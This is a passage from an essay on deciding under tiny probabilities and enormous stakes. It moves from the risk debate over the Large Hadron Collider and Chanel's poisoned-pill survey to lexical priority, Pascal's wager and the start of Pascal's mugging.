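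Giddings and Mangano's arguments also overlap, but one of the overlaps strengthens their case. If black holes don't evaporate, they probably don't lose their charge either, in which case the evidence from the Earth and the Sun applies. The argument from dense stars relies mostly on well-tested physics and observed stars. Ord and colleagues praise this layered approach.

The people involved were less independent than the arguments. Mangano worked on both papers, and four of the five members of CERN's safety group belonged to its own theory division. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, observes that CERN never presented this group as independent, whereas it had done so for the panel behind its 2003 report. The reasons for confidence had also changed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that assurances physicists gave in 1999 turned out to be substantially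 mistaken, that CERN's 2003 report relied on Hawking evaporation, and that the work on stars came only in 2008. These changes are a reason to suspect that the 2008 arguments also had faults, but each revision left CERN with more arguments for safety than before. Ord and colleagues suggest finding faults early, at little expense, by having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real.

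### Whether to stop the experiment

Ord and colleagues tested the safety report by asking how low the risk would have to be to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and about 6.5 billion people were alive in 2008, the probability of disaster had to be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the report's argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume that without a further argument, and concluded that the report should not be the last word. Ord's own overall estimate, which he gave to Bailey as a correction, was between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

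Their limit of 1,000 deaths leaves out what the world would lose by stopping. Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, estimated the collider's benefits minus its costs at about €2.9 billion, not counting unpredictable uses of its discoveries. *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015) points out that the uncertainty about administrative costs alone is about as large as that figure. The estimate probably also understates the loss from stopping in 2008, when CERN had already spent most of the construction money but most of the benefits were still to come. As a rough guide, we can divide €2.9 billion by the number of deaths that stopping would prevent on average.

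| Chance that the collider destroys the Earth | Expected deaths | Cost of stopping, per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 650,000 | €4,500 |
| 1 in a million | 6,500 | €450,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 650 | €4.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 6.5 | €450 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0065 | €450 billion |

Rich countries often spend a few million euros to prevent a death. By that standard, CERN should have cancelled the experiment if the risk was one in a million, but not if it was nearer one in a billion. Ord's range seems too high, because a disaster from black holes required several unlikely things to be true together, and the evidence from stars did not depend on Hawking's theory.

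A short delay is easier to defend. Suppose having outsiders check the argument cost €100 million, the chance of a real danger was one in 50 million, and the check had an even chance of finding it. The delay would then prevent 65 deaths on average, at about €1.5 million each.

Kent would have demanded much more. British rules for nuclear waste did not allow a risk above one in a million per year of an accident that would typically kill a handful of people. Kent scaled this up to the world's population and got a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ per year for a global catastrophe. He estimated that 10¹⁷ people might live over the next billion years, and including them lowers the limit to one in 10²². No argument that people have checked can be reliable enough to meet such a limit by itself. The waste rule also reflects the cost of safety at a waste site, where engineers may be able to meet it without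 giving up the project. Kent accepts that a full comparison of costs and benefits might justify a looser limit, but says physicists should then state openly that the benefits are worth the risk and stop calling it negligible.

His other point, that future people may count equally, is harder to answer. If they do, a one-in-a-trillion risk means an expected loss of 100,000 lives, and the price in the table's last row falls to a low €29,000 per life. Sandberg describes a stricter view held by the philosopher Nicholas Shackel, that we should never take an avoidable risk of destroying all present and future goodness, whatever the benefits. Because this view gives one harm lexical priority, it would rule out any experiment with a remaining risk above zero, however many independent arguments the physicists supplied.

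CERN went ahead and ran the collider for nearly 18 years before shutting it down for an upgrade on 29 June 2026. Boyle (2026) reports in *World's Most Powerful Collider Shuts Down for a Smashing Upgrade* that the new version should start in 2030. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of who was right in 2008, because survival was almost as likely if the risk was one in a million (99.9999 per cent) as if it was one in a trillion.

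## A pill with a tiny chance of death: what coherent preferences say about its price

CERN had to weigh the benefits of an experiment against a remote chance of killing everyone. In February 1998 the economist Olivier Chanel e-mailed 64 colleagues at a French research centre for quantitative economics about a similar choice involving only their own lives. He asked them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of which contained a deadly poison. Anyone who swallowed a pill and survived would receive a million francs (€152,450) tax-free. *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) reports that 33 refused and 31 accepted.

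Chanel asked again in January 2009. This time 57 of the original group and 63 newer members of the centre answered, and 77 of the 120 refused the pill. Among the people who answered twice, 12 had switched from yes to no and 3 from no to yes. Nine of these 15 had had children since. One parent of two didn't want to add any risk, "however tiny it may be". Someone who had switched to yes wrote that everyday life involved much bigger risks for smaller rewards.

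The choice was hypothetical, so the answers show only what people say they would do. But confusion about large numbers probably does not explain the refusals, since 84 per cent of the 1998 group had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. A one-in-a-billion chance of death shortens the life of someone with 40 years left by an average of about 1.3 seconds.

### A cent, nothing and death

The economist Kenneth Arrow discussed a starker case in 1966. Most people would rather gain a cent than gain nothing, and would rather gain nothing than die. Arrow's theory implies that they should accept a small enough chance of death to gain the cent. He admitted that this "may sound outrageous at first blush".

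The implication comes from the continuity axiom, which Stefánsson states in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* for any three outcomes A, B and C, where A is better than B and B better than C. There must be some probability p, strictly between zero and one, at which you are indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives you A with probability p and C otherwise. If the chance of C is smaller than 1 − p, you should prefer the gamble.

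Anyone who maximizes expected utility with finite utilities satisfies this axiom. Let q be the chance of death that comes with the cent. Taking the cent is better than getting nothing if

(1 − q) × U(cent) + q × U(death) > U(nothing),

which is the same as

q < [U(cent) − U(nothing)] / [U(cent) − U(death)].

The top of the fraction is above zero because a cent is better than nothing, and the bottom is finite, so the limit on q is always above zero. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, getting a cent has a utility of 1, and dying has a utility of minus a trillion, you should accept any chance of death below about one in a trillion to get the cent. If death is a million times worse than that, the limit is a million times smaller but still above zero.

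*Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) says that some of Chanel's subjects would not take a pill however small the chance of death. Expected utility theory with finite utilities cannot explain this refusal. But the paper doesn't say how many subjects felt this way, and Chanel asked about only one probability. Some subjects' comments suggest that they did have a price. Three said the amount was not big enough, and another would have accepted if almost destitute. So the experiment is good evidence that many people refuse a one-in-a-billion risk of death for €152,450, but weak evidence that anyone would refuse any risk of death, however small.

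A forum post, *VNM expected utility theory*, objects that if you prefer green socks to red ones, the continuity axiom requires you to give up some small chance of immortality to get the green ones. But that chance could be one in 10³⁰, and people regularly take far larger risks for small gains. Stefánsson gives the example of going back across a road to pick up a £5 note, but adds that people taking such risks doesn't make it irrational to refuse them.

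### What one chance in a billion is worth

Economists estimate the price of small risks from what people pay for safety and from the extra wages that dangerous jobs offer. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency, 100,000 people each say what they would pay to cut their own risk of dying that year by one in 100,000, which would prevent one death in the group on average. If each person would pay $100, the group would pay $10 million, and this total is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

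At $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is worth

$10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = $0.01,

or one cent. At the exchange rate of the time, Chanel was offering about 17 million times as much. People do tend to ask more for accepting a risk than they would pay to avoid it. A presentation published by ECHA, the European Chemicals Agency, puts the ratio for health and safety at about five, averaged over 41 experiments. That would raise the price of the pill to five cents.

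Chanel and Chichilnisky also calculate the value of life implied by refusing the pill. If someone refuses €152,450 to take a one-in-a-billion risk of death, and a euro is always worth the same to her, she values her life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output in 1998.

This figure is less absurd than it looks, because the value of a statistical life depends on two things. When the existing risk of death is low, it is approximately

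[U(alive) − U(dead)] / (utility of one more dollar).

The price of taking the pill can be enormous, either because death is extremely bad or because more money would add very little. One person who switched to refusing the pill in 2009 was happily married with twins and wanted nothing more. Expected utility theory can accommodate that refusal, although a parent with no use for the money could still give it to their children.

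A general dislike of gambling is a less convincing explanation. Blasco and Chichilnisky describe a person who treats being alive as equivalent to $2 million of wealth, and for whom extra money quickly loses its appeal. She refuses $220,000 at a risk of one in a billion but accepts it at one in ten trillion. However, their formula implies that she would pay about $690,000 to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death she already faces, which is far more than people actually pay for safety.

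The subjects may also have distrusted the offer, and reasonably so. But at $10 million per statistical life, the offer would compensate for a chance of death of about 1.7 per cent. A subject would need to think the true risk was about 17 million times the stated one for distrust alone to justify refusing.

### Putting survival first

Someone who refuses the pill at every probability of death can say that survival has lexical priority over money. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, represents this with two numbers for each outcome instead of one. Death scores (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). You multiply by probabilities as usual, and the second number only breaks ties. Taking the pill has a first number of −0.000000001 and refusing has a first number of 0, so no amount of money, which only affects the second number, can make up the difference.

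These preferences are coherent. Smith notes that if you drop continuity and keep the other standard axioms, you can still represent a person's preferences with lists of numbers like these. Lists also work better than giving death an infinite disutility. Suppose a patient will die without treatment, and a doctor can choose between three drugs whose chances of killing the patient are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in 100 million. If death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have the same expected utility, but the lists correctly rank the third highest.

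Stefánsson challenges this position by making the bad outcome worse in small steps. Most people who refuse the pill would presumably accept, for enough money, some tiny chance of dying one day earlier than they otherwise would. It also seems that a lower probability could make up for losing two days instead of one. If that holds at every step from one day to 40 years, the person should accept some small chance of immediate death. To avoid this conclusion, she has to say that at some point losing one more day is so much worse that no reduction in probability can compensate for it. Stefánsson shows that she can consistently place that point where outcomes become catastrophic, but it is hard to see why one particular day should make that difference.

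Graciela Chichilnisky proposes a less extreme alternative with three axioms. A ranking of gambles must depend on their utilities in a linear and continuous way, it must be sensitive to frequent events, and it must be sensitive to rare ones. The last axiom means that for at least one pair of options, changing what happens in an event can reverse the ranking however improbable the event is. Expected utility is "insensitive" in this technical sense, although it still puts a price of one cent on the pill. When there are finitely many options, a rule close to Chichilnisky's gives each option the value

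λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × (utility of its worst outcome),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the person relies on expected utility.

Blasco and Chichilnisky apply the rule to someone for whom life is worth L dollars and every dollar counts the same. From their formula, we can work out that she takes the pill if the payment is more than

(1 − λ) × L + λ × p × L,

where p is the chance of death. If L is $3 million and λ is 0.9, she asks for $300,000 plus $2.7 million times p. At one in a billion the second part is about a quarter of a cent, and even at one in 1,000 it is only $2,700. So she charges a nearly flat fee for any exposure to death. That fits someone who refuses $220,000 at every probability but would accept a larger sum, which lexical priority does not.

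The calculation assumes that refusing the pill is perfectly safe, but a person who refuses might still die that afternoon from a stroke. Death is then the worst outcome of both options, so the second term no longer favours refusing and the choice depends on expected utility. Under the rule, she should now take the pill for as little as a cent. The rule supports refusing only if she overlooks every other way she might die.

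Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, tested the theory on 50 students, who compared gambles about being locked in a room for different lengths of time. When the gambles included 40 years, the students had to name the chance of 40 years that would make a gamble exactly as bad as a guaranteed shorter confinement, and 52 per cent gave answers that expected utility did not predict. But anyone who names a chance above zero has made the kind of trade that continuity requires. An unexpected answer may mean only that 40 years is much worse for the student than their choices about shorter periods suggested.

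### What a person who put survival first would do

Lexical priority would affect much more than a person's attitude to poisoned pills. Smith imagines that a friend feels a headache coming on, and that a short drive to the pharmacy has a one-in-100-million chance of killing somebody, which is ten times the risk from Chanel's pill. If life has lexical priority over headaches, you must not go, however many friends have headaches.

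Nearly everything a person does changes her chance of dying, if only slightly, including going out for dinner, staying up late and taking the stairs. If she put survival ahead of everything else, she could consider pleasure, friendship and money for their own sake only when two options were equally risky. That would almost never happen, so they would hardly ever matter except as means of staying alive. She would also have to choose the period over which to minimize her risk, since everybody dies eventually and the safest plan for today may not be the safest for the next 30 years.

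Even this person should not spend everything on removing one tiny risk. Suppose she has $1,000 and can buy either a device that removes a one-in-a-billion risk of death or a smoke alarm that cuts her chance of dying in a fire from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. She should buy the alarm, because it reduces her risk by 500,000 times as much. She wants the lowest total risk, so eliminating one particular risk has no special value for her.

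She should therefore probably take Chanel's pill. If $10 million spent on safety prevents one death on average, spending the prize of about $170,000 on her own safety could reduce her risk of death by around 1.7 per cent, or 17 million times the risk from the pill. Taking the pill would still lower her overall risk even if her spending were a million times less effective. Only someone who could no longer buy any useful safety would have a reason to refuse.

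Some defenders of lexical priority avoid these results by ignoring very small risks. Chad Lee-Stronach argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) that lexical theories can then give satisfactory guidance. In one of Smith's examples, the chance of a fatal accident on the drive to the pharmacy is below the cut-off of one in 50 million, so you may ignore it and drive. But Smith also describes a pile of pills with a one-in-100-million chance of poison. If we list each pill as a separate outcome, every outcome falls below the cut-off, including the harmless ones, which leaves nothing to base a decision on.

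Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, whatever their probability. A fatal crash on a short drive is abnormal and calls for an explanation, whereas picking the poisoned pill needs no more explanation than picking any other. This is probably the best defence of someone who drives to work but refuses the pill. Its disadvantage is that she may ignore the more dangerous of two risks and pay any amount to avoid the other.

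### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Moral theories that absolutely forbid some act face the same difficulty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers the view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever the benefits. If the ban covers any probability of innocence above zero, courts can never convict anyone. If it covers only certain innocence, it will almost never apply. The remaining option is to apply the ban only when the probability of innocence is above some threshold.

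The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes an objection to probability thresholds from Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can prevent each avalanche only by shooting the skier. Your moral theory allows you to shoot deliberate killers but absolutely forbids you to shoot people who don't know what they are doing. Suppose the theory forbids shooting when the chance of killing an innocent person is above 10 per cent, and each skier, independently, has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one, but you may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6 per cent.

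You could consider each shot separately, but then it would matter how many bullets you had. If a single bullet could stop both skiers, firing it would carry a risk of 11.6 per cent and break the rule. A threshold for pills has the same problem. Someone who ignores risks below one in 50 million could swallow 100 of Chanel's pills one at a time but not all at once, because together they have a one-in-10-million chance of killing her.

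Another reply, from Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, applies the threshold to each possible victim, so you may shoot both skiers because neither has more than a 6 per cent chance of being wronged. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one person who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by firing a nuclear missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. With a threshold of 10 per cent per person, the rule forbids the shot but allows the missile, since each inhabitant has only a 10 per cent chance of being killed.

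Huemer would give the forbidden act a large but finite weight W, so that a probability p of committing it has weight p × W. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to keep part of the absolute ban by using bounded utility. Suppose that saving lives can add at most 100 units of utility, however many you save, and that killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Then you may never knowingly kill an innocent person to save others, but you may take a risk of just under 10 per cent of killing one if you can save enough people. A person can value her own life in the same way. If all the money in the world would add less utility than death would take away, she will never sell her life, but she can still accept a one-in-a-billion risk of death for a large enough payment. She can therefore hold that no amount of money is worth her life without giving her life lexical priority over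 money.

### The last bullet and the last risk

Many people will pay extra to get rid of a risk completely. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky discuss a problem from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. You have to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but you can first pay to have one bullet removed. Would you pay more to go from one bullet to none, or from four to three? Kahneman and Tversky report that most people would pay more to remove the only bullet.

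Expected utility usually gives the opposite answer. Suppose you care about money only while you are alive, and give death a utility of zero. With one bullet you have a 5/6 chance of surviving, so you would pay until your utility if you lived had fallen by a sixth. Going from four bullets to three raises your chance of surviving from 2/6 to 3/6. The most you would pay, y, out of your wealth w satisfies

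3/6 × U(w − y) = 2/6 × U(w),

so you would pay until your utility had fallen by a third. You can afford to be freer with your money because there is a good chance that you won't live to miss it. (If survival is worth so much to you that you would hand over everything in both cases, the two prices are the same.)

The prices are also equal if a dollar matters as much to you after your death as before it, perhaps because you want to leave it to your family. To justify paying more to remove the only bullet, you would have to either care more about money if you died, perhaps because your children would then depend on your savings, or count the relief of knowing that the gun is empty as part of the outcome. Expected utility theory allows both, but neither seems to be most people's reason for paying more.

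Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber found a similar pattern among shoppers in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (1987). They described an insecticide that caused 15 inhalation poisonings and 15 child poisonings for every 10,000 bottles sold. Parents would pay an extra $2.38 a bottle to reduce both figures to 5, and an extra $8.09 to reduce both to zero. So for each drop of one poisoning of each kind per 10,000 bottles, they would pay an average of about 24 cents a bottle between 15 and 5, and $1.14 between 5 and zero.

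For risks this small, expected utility theory predicts that people will pay almost the same amount for each equal reduction. Parents might reasonably pay extra for a product so safe that they needn't lock it away or worry about it, since they are also buying convenience and peace of mind. But if they pay extra only because the risk reaches zero, they may be spending money that would have prevented more injuries elsewhere.

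Other people ignore small risks. In a laboratory experiment, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey (1993, *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*) had people bid real money for insurance. When a loss was fairly likely, most bids were close to the expected loss. When it was very unlikely, some people bid nothing and others bid several times the expected loss.

A bid of zero can make sense if the expected loss is a few cents and not worth thinking about, although maximizing expected utility would still mean paying a little. The high bids are harder to defend, because a small loss barely changes how much a person needs her next dollar, so she has little reason to pay much more than the expected loss. Fear may explain some high bids. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that strong emotions lead people to neglect probabilities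 and exaggerate the benefits of precautions. The average of the two groups' bids could be close to the expected loss even if hardly anyone bid that amount, so an average price for a very small risk may be a poor guide to what any particular person would pay.

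## Pascal's wager: an infinite stake

As long as death has a finite utility, some chance of it is small enough to accept for a cent. In notes published in 1670, after his death, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal described a stake for which no chance is small enough to ignore. He thought that nobody can know whether God exists, but that everybody has to live either as a believer or not, and that believers will enjoy eternal happiness if God exists.

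The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* puts the argument in a table, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers. Wagering for God means living in a way that fosters belief, since most people can't simply decide to believe.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If p is your probability that God exists, the expected utilities are

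EU(for) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

EU(against) = p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite.

Any positive number times infinity is infinity, so one chance in 10³⁰ that God exists works as well as an even chance. It also doesn't matter how great the sacrifices of a religious life are, provided they are finite. Pascal concluded that "you must give all". You avoid this conclusion only if you give God's existence a probability of exactly zero. By the usual convention 0 × ∞ is 0, so you would then compare only f₁ with f₃, and might well prefer not to live religiously.

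So if Pascal's table is right, a person who refuses to assign God's existence a probability of zero must trade everything she has for a chance of salvation. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, imagine a dial that controls your chance of salvation. You prefer the gamble to a guaranteed $1 at every setting above zero, but prefer the dollar once the dial reaches zero. No setting makes the gamble worth exactly a dollar, which violates continuity.

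The same arithmetic applies to an infinitely bad outcome. An act with any chance of it, however small, has an expected utility of −∞. A precaution that reduced the probability from one in a trillion to zero would make the expected utility finite, so it would be worth any finite sacrifice. But a precaution that reduced it from one in ten to one in a trillion would be worth nothing, because the expected utility would still be −∞. This is a problem for the argument, because under Cromwell's rule no precaution reduces the probability to zero.

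### Why every act has the same value

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, developed this problem from earlier points by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Your expected utility is

1/2 × ∞ + 1/2 × (a finite number) = ∞,

which is the same as if you had wagered for God outright. Philosophers call this a mixed strategy. You could equally wager for God only if your ticket wins a lottery. You could also forget about the whole thing and go for a beer, because there is some chance that you will end up a believer anyway. Even a devil-worshipper might convert. If every act has a positive probability of ending in belief, every act has infinite expected utility, and Pascal's premises don't favour any of them. Regularity would guarantee those positive probabilities, but Hájek notes that the coin toss is already enough to show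 that the argument is invalid.

In *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* (2011), Monton replied that a person who tosses the coin and gets tails is back where she started. If tossing was rational before, it is rational again, and if she keeps tossing, she will eventually get heads with probability 1. Robertson answered that she could make heads less and less likely. If she rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, wagering for God only if she rolls a 1, the chance that she ever does so is 1/2. Easwaran and Monton then proved that she would be certain to wager for God if she could make uncountably many attempts, which nobody can. In any case, if all acts are tied, she is permitted to toss again but not required to, and she may have the beer instead.

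Infinite harms produce the same tie, as in the doctor's choice between three drugs. Suppose someone regards a worldwide plague as infinitely bad, and thinks its probability is one in 1,000 if a certain laboratory stays open and one in a million if it closes, since a plague could also start in the wild. Expected utility gives her no reason to close the laboratory, even if nothing would be lost by closing it. If she thought the plague was only a trillion times worse than losing the laboratory, she would have a strong reason to close it.

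### Rival gods

Pascal's table has only one god in it. The French philosopher Denis Diderot objected in 1746 that an imam could use the same argument. James Cargile later showed how easy it is to invent more gods by imagining, for each real number, a god who likes contemplating that number best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master", who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't. If he has any chance of existing, wagering for or against God carries a chance of an infinite prize either way.

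Defenders answer that some gods are more probable than others, for example because a tradition supports them or their nature is simpler. This may well be true, but it doesn't help, because the size of a probability makes no difference in Pascal's calculation as long as it is above zero.

The problem gets worse if the gods also impose infinite punishments. An act that might lead to either heaven or hell has an expected utility of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Tarsney (2019) notes in *Exceeding Expectations* that such an act is not better than, worse than or equal to any other. Dismissing the wager as ridiculous doesn't help. If you give even a tiny probability to Pascal's having described your situation correctly, the infinities enter your calculations.

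The rival-gods objection also applies to infinite harms. The laboratory might leak a virus, but it might also develop the vaccine that stops a wild one, so there is some chance of an infinite disaster whether we close it or keep it open.

### What the repairs cost

George Schlesinger proposed a tie-breaker for cases where several options have infinite expected utility, which is to choose the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. This favours wagering for God outright over tossing a coin to decide. For harms, the corresponding rule is to choose the option with the lowest probability of the infinite harm, so the laboratory should close if that makes a plague less likely overall. Roy Sorensen objected that the tie-breaker is ad hoc. A more serious problem is that it gives the infinite outcome lexical priority, so any difference in its probability, however small, outweighs all finite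 considerations. The woman who fears the plague would need to know things that nobody knows, such as whether giving the laboratory's staff an extra week's holiday raises or lowers the probability of a plague by one in 10³⁰.

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, gives comparisons of this kind a better foundation by replacing utilities with ratios. The value of option A relative to option B, measured from a base point Z, is

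U(A, B; Z) = (U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z)).

Bartha treats the ratio as basic, so nobody has to divide infinity by infinity. If B is salvation, Z is an ordinary life and A is an even chance of the two, the ratio is 1/2, so A is worse than certain salvation. The drawback is a more complicated theory, which needs a base point because there is no worst possible option to measure from.

Another repair uses infinite numbers that behave more like ordinary ones. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) uses John Conway's surreal numbers, which include an infinite number ω for which ω/2 is smaller than ω, ω + 1 is larger, and ω − ω is 0. An even chance of heaven is then worth half as much as a certainty of heaven. This method can also rank gambles with several gods. In the paper's example, Zeus rewards only his followers, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards only atheists. Each reward is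 worth ω, each punishment is worth −ω, and a life in a godless world is worth 100.

| Probability of Zeus, Athena, Apollo, no god | Worship Zeus | Be an atheist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 10 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.1ω + 50 | 0.3ω + 50 |

Worshipping Zeus is better on the first set of probabilities, and atheism is better on the second. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager is coherent but can't achieve Pascal's aim of making a religious life rational whatever the evidence.

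Surreal numbers have problems of their own. Pascal wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing, and he thought of salvation as the best possible thing. But with surreal numbers, ω + 1 is better than ω, and ω² is infinitely better. Hájek argues that every version of the wager faces a dilemma. If salvation is so good that nothing could improve it, a small chance of it seems to be as good as a large one. If a small chance is worth less, there could be something better than salvation. Jackson and Rogers would give up the idea that salvation is the best possible thing, since a 90 per cent chance of an infinite good is surely better than a 10 per cent chance. That seems right, and people worried about plagues don't need any outcome to be the best possible. But they do have to accept that larger infinities outweigh smaller ones, even when the larger ones are less likely. In another of Chen and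 Rubio's examples, Apollo has a probability of only 0.1 but offers a much larger infinity than Zeus, which is enough to make atheism the best choice.

Surreal numbers also let a person decline the wager without violating regularity, because she can give God an infinitesimal probability instead of zero. If that probability is 1/ω, an infinite reward of ω adds only 1/ω × ω = 1 to her expected utility, which an ordinary pleasure could outweigh. Pascal seems to have anticipated this, since he required that there not be "an infinity of chances of loss".

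Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, builds infinite values by adding up an endless future using the hyperreal numbers, in which the endless run of heads had an infinitesimal probability. One unit of happiness a day forever is worth ω and two units a day 2ω, so a chance p of an eternity worth kω is worth pkω. But Ord has no principled reason for choosing ω as the place to stop adding. The method also can't settle every case. If a life brings one unit of happiness on the first day, two of misery on the second, three of happiness on the third and so on, the total is either a little over ω/2 or exactly −ω/2, depending on an arbitrary choice in constructing the numbers.

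The simplest repair is to make heaven's value finite. Hájek points out that only finitely many people will ever consider the wager, so there must be a smallest positive probability that any of them assigns to God's existence. Suppose it is one in a billion, and that living religiously means losing 10 units of utility if there is no God. A heaven worth a little over 10 billion units then makes the wager worth taking for everyone except those whose probability is zero or infinitesimal. Mixed strategies are no longer a problem, because half of 10 billion is less than 10 billion, and continuity holds. However, the argument no longer works for every possible positive probability. A new sceptic at one in a trillion could decline, and Pascal would have to promise a thousand times as much. He would also need a reason, independent of the argument, to think heaven is that good.

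### From large finite prizes to infinite ones

Someone might hope to keep infinity out of her decisions by caring only about finite things. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this is difficult for anyone whose theory is "reckless". A reckless theory holds that, for any sure finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good that would be better to have with that probability. Their argument doesn't assume expected utility. Compare three prospects:

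- A: a one-in-a-trillion chance of infinitely many happy years
- B: a one-in-a-trillion chance of y happy years, where y is finite
- C: 100 happy years for certain

If the theory is reckless, some value of y makes B better than C. A is at least as good as B, because it pays off in the same circumstances and pays more. So A is better than C. The same reasoning works for any probability above zero and any finite number of years in C. Beckstead and Thomas call the result infinity obsession, meaning that any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any guaranteed finite payoff.

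They note that harms raise similar problems. Suppose someone would accept 50 years of certain suffering to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite period of suffering. She should surely also accept the 50 years to avoid the same chance of suffering forever. If she would make such a trade at every probability and for any finite number of years, she has to accept any finite amount of suffering to remove any chance of an infinite harm. This conclusion doesn't depend on assuming that a particular harm is infinitely bad.

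With one more plausible assumption, a higher chance of an infinite payoff is always better than a lower one, however much finite good comes with the lower one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. These descendants could build a utopia, but if they were obsessed with infinity, they would probably use nearly all their resources to look for infinite payoffs, and would stop only if they became completely certain that there were none.

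People obsessed with infinite value might behave more normally than this suggests. A flourishing civilization is probably in the best position to find an infinite good if there is one, so these people would still want to prevent disasters and look after their descendants. But their reasons would be strange. Their main reason not to smoke would be that they might live long enough for somebody to discover how to give them infinite value, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

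### Whether zero is an honest answer

Giving God, or the infinite harm, a probability of zero would avoid all this. Some atheists have a reason to do so that is independent of the wager. They think the idea of an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being is contradictory, and Lindley allowed zeros for contradictions. But their arguments may be flawed, and even a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw is enough for Pascal's argument to work. Hájek and Jackson compare Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is necessarily true or necessarily false, but someone who hasn't seen a proof shouldn't be certain either way.

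A person who chooses zero because she dislikes the alternative has a weaker case. Suppose she would give God one chance in a million if heaven lasted a week, but gives zero once she hears that it lasts forever. Perhaps an eternal heaven is less likely than a short one, but she needs a reason to think so, and her reluctance to go to church is not evidence about God. She is letting the stakes alter her probability, which would have been a mistake for the engineer with the dam too. Conditionalization also could never move her from zero, however strong the evidence she later saw.

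Pascal can hardly object to people who disbelieve for the sake of comfort, since he advised people to cultivate a belief for its rewards and admitted that doing so would dull their minds. But anyone who objects to his advice should object equally to disbelief for the sake of comfort.

She can keep her probability of one in a million and question the infinite utility instead. A plague that killed everyone alive would kill about eight billion people, and any estimate of how many people might otherwise have lived later is also finite. To call the loss infinite, she would need to believe in something like an endless future. Beckstead and Thomas think that current cosmology leaves infinite payoffs possible, so she can't dismiss that belief just because it is inconvenient. But how much an endless future matters to her depends partly on her values. If she finds that, given her utilities, she should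 give up everything for one chance in 10³⁰, she may reasonably decide that they did not describe what she cares about. She can't revise her probabilities for that reason, because they are supposed to describe the world.

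## Pascal's mugging: an enormous finite stake

If every stake is finite, each disaster has some probability below which preventing it isn't worth giving up everything. But somebody can always describe a bigger disaster. In 2007 Yudkowsky published *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you give him five dollars.

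The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high, and the known universe doesn't have enough atoms to write it out in digits. Adding a fourth arrow increases the number far more than adding the third did.

### Why the threat can outgrow its probability

The obvious reply is that a bigger threat is harder to believe. Let P(N) be the probability that paying will save N people, so the expected number saved is N × P(N). If P(N) never exceeds c / N for some fixed number c, the expected number saved never exceeds c, and the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger N. The threat works only if P(N) falls more slowly than 1 / N.

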